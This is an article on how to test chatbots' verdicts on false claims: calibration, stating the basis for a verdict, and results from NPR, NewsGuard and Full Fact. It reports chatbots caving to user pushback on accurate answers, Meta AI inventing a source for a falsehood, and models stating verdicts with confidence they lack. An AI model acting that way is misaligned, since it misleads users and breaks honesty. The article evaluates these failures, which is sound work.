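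For some claims, testers can get a better answer by waiting for the outcome. If a rumour says that a minister will resign by Friday, the outcome is known by Saturday, and a model asked before then can't have seen it in training. Testers can score the model's stated probability with the Brier or log score, without using a fact-checker's scale. The method is slow, though. A chatbot that calls 20 such claims "definitely false" each week needs 15 weeks to reach 300, and the company may have changed the model by then. Some claims are also never settled, and testers who drop them may be dropping the hardest ones.

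For claims about the past, the right verdict depends on when it is given. "Unresolved" may be the best answer at first but a poor one after reporters have looked into the story. NewsGuard, a company that tracks online falsehoods, tests chatbots on claims in the month they are spreading. It explains in *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology* that models start to cite debunks as they appear. A late test can therefore measure whether the chatbot found someone else's verdict.

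Testers could save the evidence available when the model judges a claim and ask several people which verdict it supports. They should also record what later turns out to be true. The two answers can differ even if nobody made a mistake, because good evidence sometimes supports a false conclusion. Testers can use the saved evidence to check whether the model judged a single claim sensibly, and the later outcomes to check whether its verdicts are calibrated over many claims.

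### Why a verdict should carry its basis

The playbook study shows how to test a model on claims it has little chance of knowing about. Its main model, the old GPT-4o-mini, had training data up to October 2023. The researchers asked it about 20 topics in later news and kept the eight events that it dated after its cutoff and could recall no facts about. A second model, GPT-4o, wrote 800 false claims about these events, which included the 2024 Paris Olympics and the collapse of a bridge in Baltimore.

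GPT-4o-mini then labelled each claim true, false or uncertain and chose one of four grounds for its verdict. The prompt included a warning that recognising a familiar kind of story is not a factual basis.

| Basis that the model reported | Number of the 800 claims |
|---|---|
| No reliable basis | 398 |
| General knowledge | 370 |
| Familiar conspiracy pattern | 31 |
| A recalled fact | 1 |

On a five-point scale, its average confidence was 4.4 when it cited general knowledge and 2.3 when it reported no reliable basis. It reported no reliable basis for only 17% of the claims about the 2024 World Economic Forum, because general knowledge is enough to reject a story about the forum implanting microchips in people. For the Olympics, the bridge collapse and two other events, the share was 55% to 63%. You can't tell from general knowledge, for instance, whether six or eight workers died in the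 collapse.

The basis that the model reported predicted how well it judged the claims, so readers can use it to decide how far to trust a verdict. In the main test, the model answered as various simulated Americans and rated the believability of claims on a scale from 1 to 7. It rated 40 true claims and the 240 false ones described earlier, 108 of which had no reliable basis. True claims averaged 4.03. False claims averaged about 2.8 when the model could assess them from general knowledge and 3.75 when it had no basis, which is only slightly below the average for true claims.

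A model's knowledge cutoff doesn't reliably show whether it has a basis for judging a claim, so asking the model is still necessary. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash had training data from after the events, yet it reported no basis for judging 105 of the 240 false claims. GPT-4o had invented these claims, so they had never circulated, and training data can cover an event without showing whether a particular detail is made up. The researchers asked about the basis only for false claims, so their results don't show how often a model would say it had no basis before rejecting a true report, such as the news of Maduro's capture.

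The researchers also gave the models a briefing on common tactics of misinformation, with a reminder that persuasive wording doesn't make a claim false. For claims the model had no basis to judge, this widened GPT-4o-mini's gap between true and false claims from 0.28 to 1.66 points. Without the reminder, the briefing lowered Gemini's trust in true claims from 5.26 to 4.82 and didn't reduce its belief in false ones. Style can help a model judge a claim it knows nothing about, but I don't see how it could justify more than "probably false".

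When a chatbot states the basis for its verdict, a tester can also catch some mistakes from a single verdict, without knowing the correct answer. If the chatbot calls a claim "definitely false" but gives its basis as "no reliable basis", the verdict is wrong even if the claim is false. With more claims, the tester can calculate a separate error rate for each basis and check whether verdicts based on general knowledge deserve as much confidence as those based on documents.

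### How public chatbots do

NPR and NewsGuard tested six popular chatbots in July 2026. According to Huo, they took 15 false stories spread by or for Russia, China and Iran and wrote two questions about each, a neutral one, such as "did this happen?", and one that assumed the story was true. After Russia shelled a historic monastery, for example, the testers asked why Ukraine had bombed it, and all six chatbots rejected the premise.

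On average, the chatbots debunked the stories about three-quarters of the time. They left the stories unchallenged less often than ordinary search results did, while the AI summaries at the top of search pages did so more often. The chatbots also explained their evidence well in some answers. For example, when asked how many people had signed a petition against Taiwan's president, ChatGPT pointed out that the figures seemed to come from Chinese state media and affiliated accounts.

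The test measures only accuracy and can penalise hedged answers. To count as a debunk, an answer to a neutral question had to open with a correct yes or no, analyse the claim accurately and reach the right conclusion. NPR classed answers that met only some of these conditions as "muddled" and counted them as failures, along with answers that met none. A chatbot that began with "I can't confirm this yet" would fail the first condition, even if it had good reasons for its uncertainty.

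Google objected that many of the answers marked as failures gave useful context. An answer from Meta AI shows why NPR was strict. When asked about a false story that thousands of Ukrainian soldiers had stayed in France illegally, Meta AI attributed the story to a French magazine, which had never published it. It said only in the sixth paragraph that it had found no official confirmation. The researcher Morgan Wack told NPR that such caveats are better than nothing but do little good after a long repetition of the falsehood. I think he's right, but the scoring should still distinguish this answer from one that expresses doubt in its first sentence.

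NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) reports a similar result for January 2026, when 11 chatbots tested on 10 false claims repeated the falsehood more than 28% of the time. Both tests used only false claims, so neither could measure how often chatbots wrongly deny true stories.

In August 2026, Full Fact published an analysis of 39 major errors that chatbots had made over five months when its staff asked them about claims and pictures it was checking. ChatGPT, Grok and Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted a fake picture of a human chain around an Iranian power plant. But Grok also denied that Zohran Mamdani was the mayor of New York, and Gemini 3.1 Pro dismissed real footage of a market fire from 2020 as AI-generated, then did so again after Full Fact had published the correct answer. The analysis doesn't give the total number of questions, so nobody can calculate an error rate from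 it, and it doesn't score uncertainty.

For its newer benchmark, *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the charity Full Fact put the same 22 questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks in 2026 and scored the answers by hand on five criteria. Transparency covers whether a chatbot communicates uncertainty and admits its limitations, and timeliness includes whether it recognises that its knowledge may be out of date. The other criteria are factuality, consistency and civic responsibility.

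Many answers were reliable, and no chatbot repeated the central falsehood behind the more sensitive civic questions. But some answers presented outdated figures as current, or gave rules from one part of the UK as if they applied everywhere. A plain caveat would have made these answers more accurate.

Scoring whether a chatbot mentions uncertainty doesn't show whether it hedges the answers that are more likely to be wrong. Full Fact could check this with its existing data by comparing the error rates of hedged and unhedged answers.

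All three regular tests are too small to support a promise of 1 in 100. Asking 22 questions on 70 days produces up to 1,540 answers from each chatbot, which is plenty for measuring consistency, but the answers cover only 22 subjects no matter how often the questions are repeated.

| Test | Separate claims or questions | Error rate that a perfect score would still allow | Scores uncertainty? |
|---|---|---|---|
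| Huo | 15 | 18% | No |
| NewsGuard | 10 | 26% | No |
| Full Fact | 22 | 13% | Partly |

Larger tests measure other things. The company Forum AI put more than 3,100 news questions to ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok. According to Bloomberg's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026), 90% of the answers about elections failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources. Only about 36% contained a factual error, so most of the failures must have been for bias or choice of sources. The Star's *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026) adds that the chatbots' confidence often made bad answers more misleading.

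A verdict can also change during a conversation. IBTimes UK's *All 15 AI Models Eventually Agreed with False Climate Claims When Challenged* (2026) reports on research backed by UNESCO and University College London, in which every model tested abandoned accurate answers after users pushed back. Most tests score only the first reply, so they miss these reversals. A "definitely false" verdict protects the user very little if the chatbot then agrees with the claim because the user insists. Testers should challenge a sample of verdicts without offering new evidence and count how many the chatbot maintains.

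### What developers ask of their models

In its reply to NPR, OpenAI pointed to its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave and includes the instruction to "focus on evidence-based information from reliable sources". An Anthropic spokesperson told NPR that the company designs Claude "to note when claims are disputed or when sources may conflict". Both statements fit the fifth view, in which a model reports the evidence and any disagreement.

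The first Model Spec, from May 2024, ranked five outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for Claude says Claude should be calibrated and avoid conveying more or less confidence than it has. This combines the second and third views.

A ranking like OpenAI's isn't enough to determine when a model should hedge and when it should decline, because the right threshold depends on the size of the penalties and the ranking gives only their order.

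It also works badly for graded verdicts if graders apply it to one answer at a time. When a model calls a claim with a 20% chance of being true "probably false" and the claim turns out to be true, the verdict counts as a hedged wrong answer, which ranks below saying nothing. But a model that uses the phrase properly should get this result for one in five such claims, so only a score added up over many claims can reward proper use.

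NewsGuard found in 2025 that commercial chatbots which had declined some of its prompts a year earlier now answered all of them, and got 35% wrong. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) reports that developers had updated the chatbots to decline less often and had given them web access. These changes made the answers more useful for some prompts but also led the chatbots to spread more falsehoods. Neither the 2024 ranking nor a calibration rule would favour replacing "I don't know" with a confident error.

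Outsiders could judge whether the written rules work if developers published calibration results for verdicts in their system cards, the reports that accompany new models. A table could list each verdict and its basis, how many recent claims received it, and what share of those turned out to be true. The "definitely false" row for breaking news would alone need at least 300 claims, and the test would need enough true stories to show whether the model rejects them.
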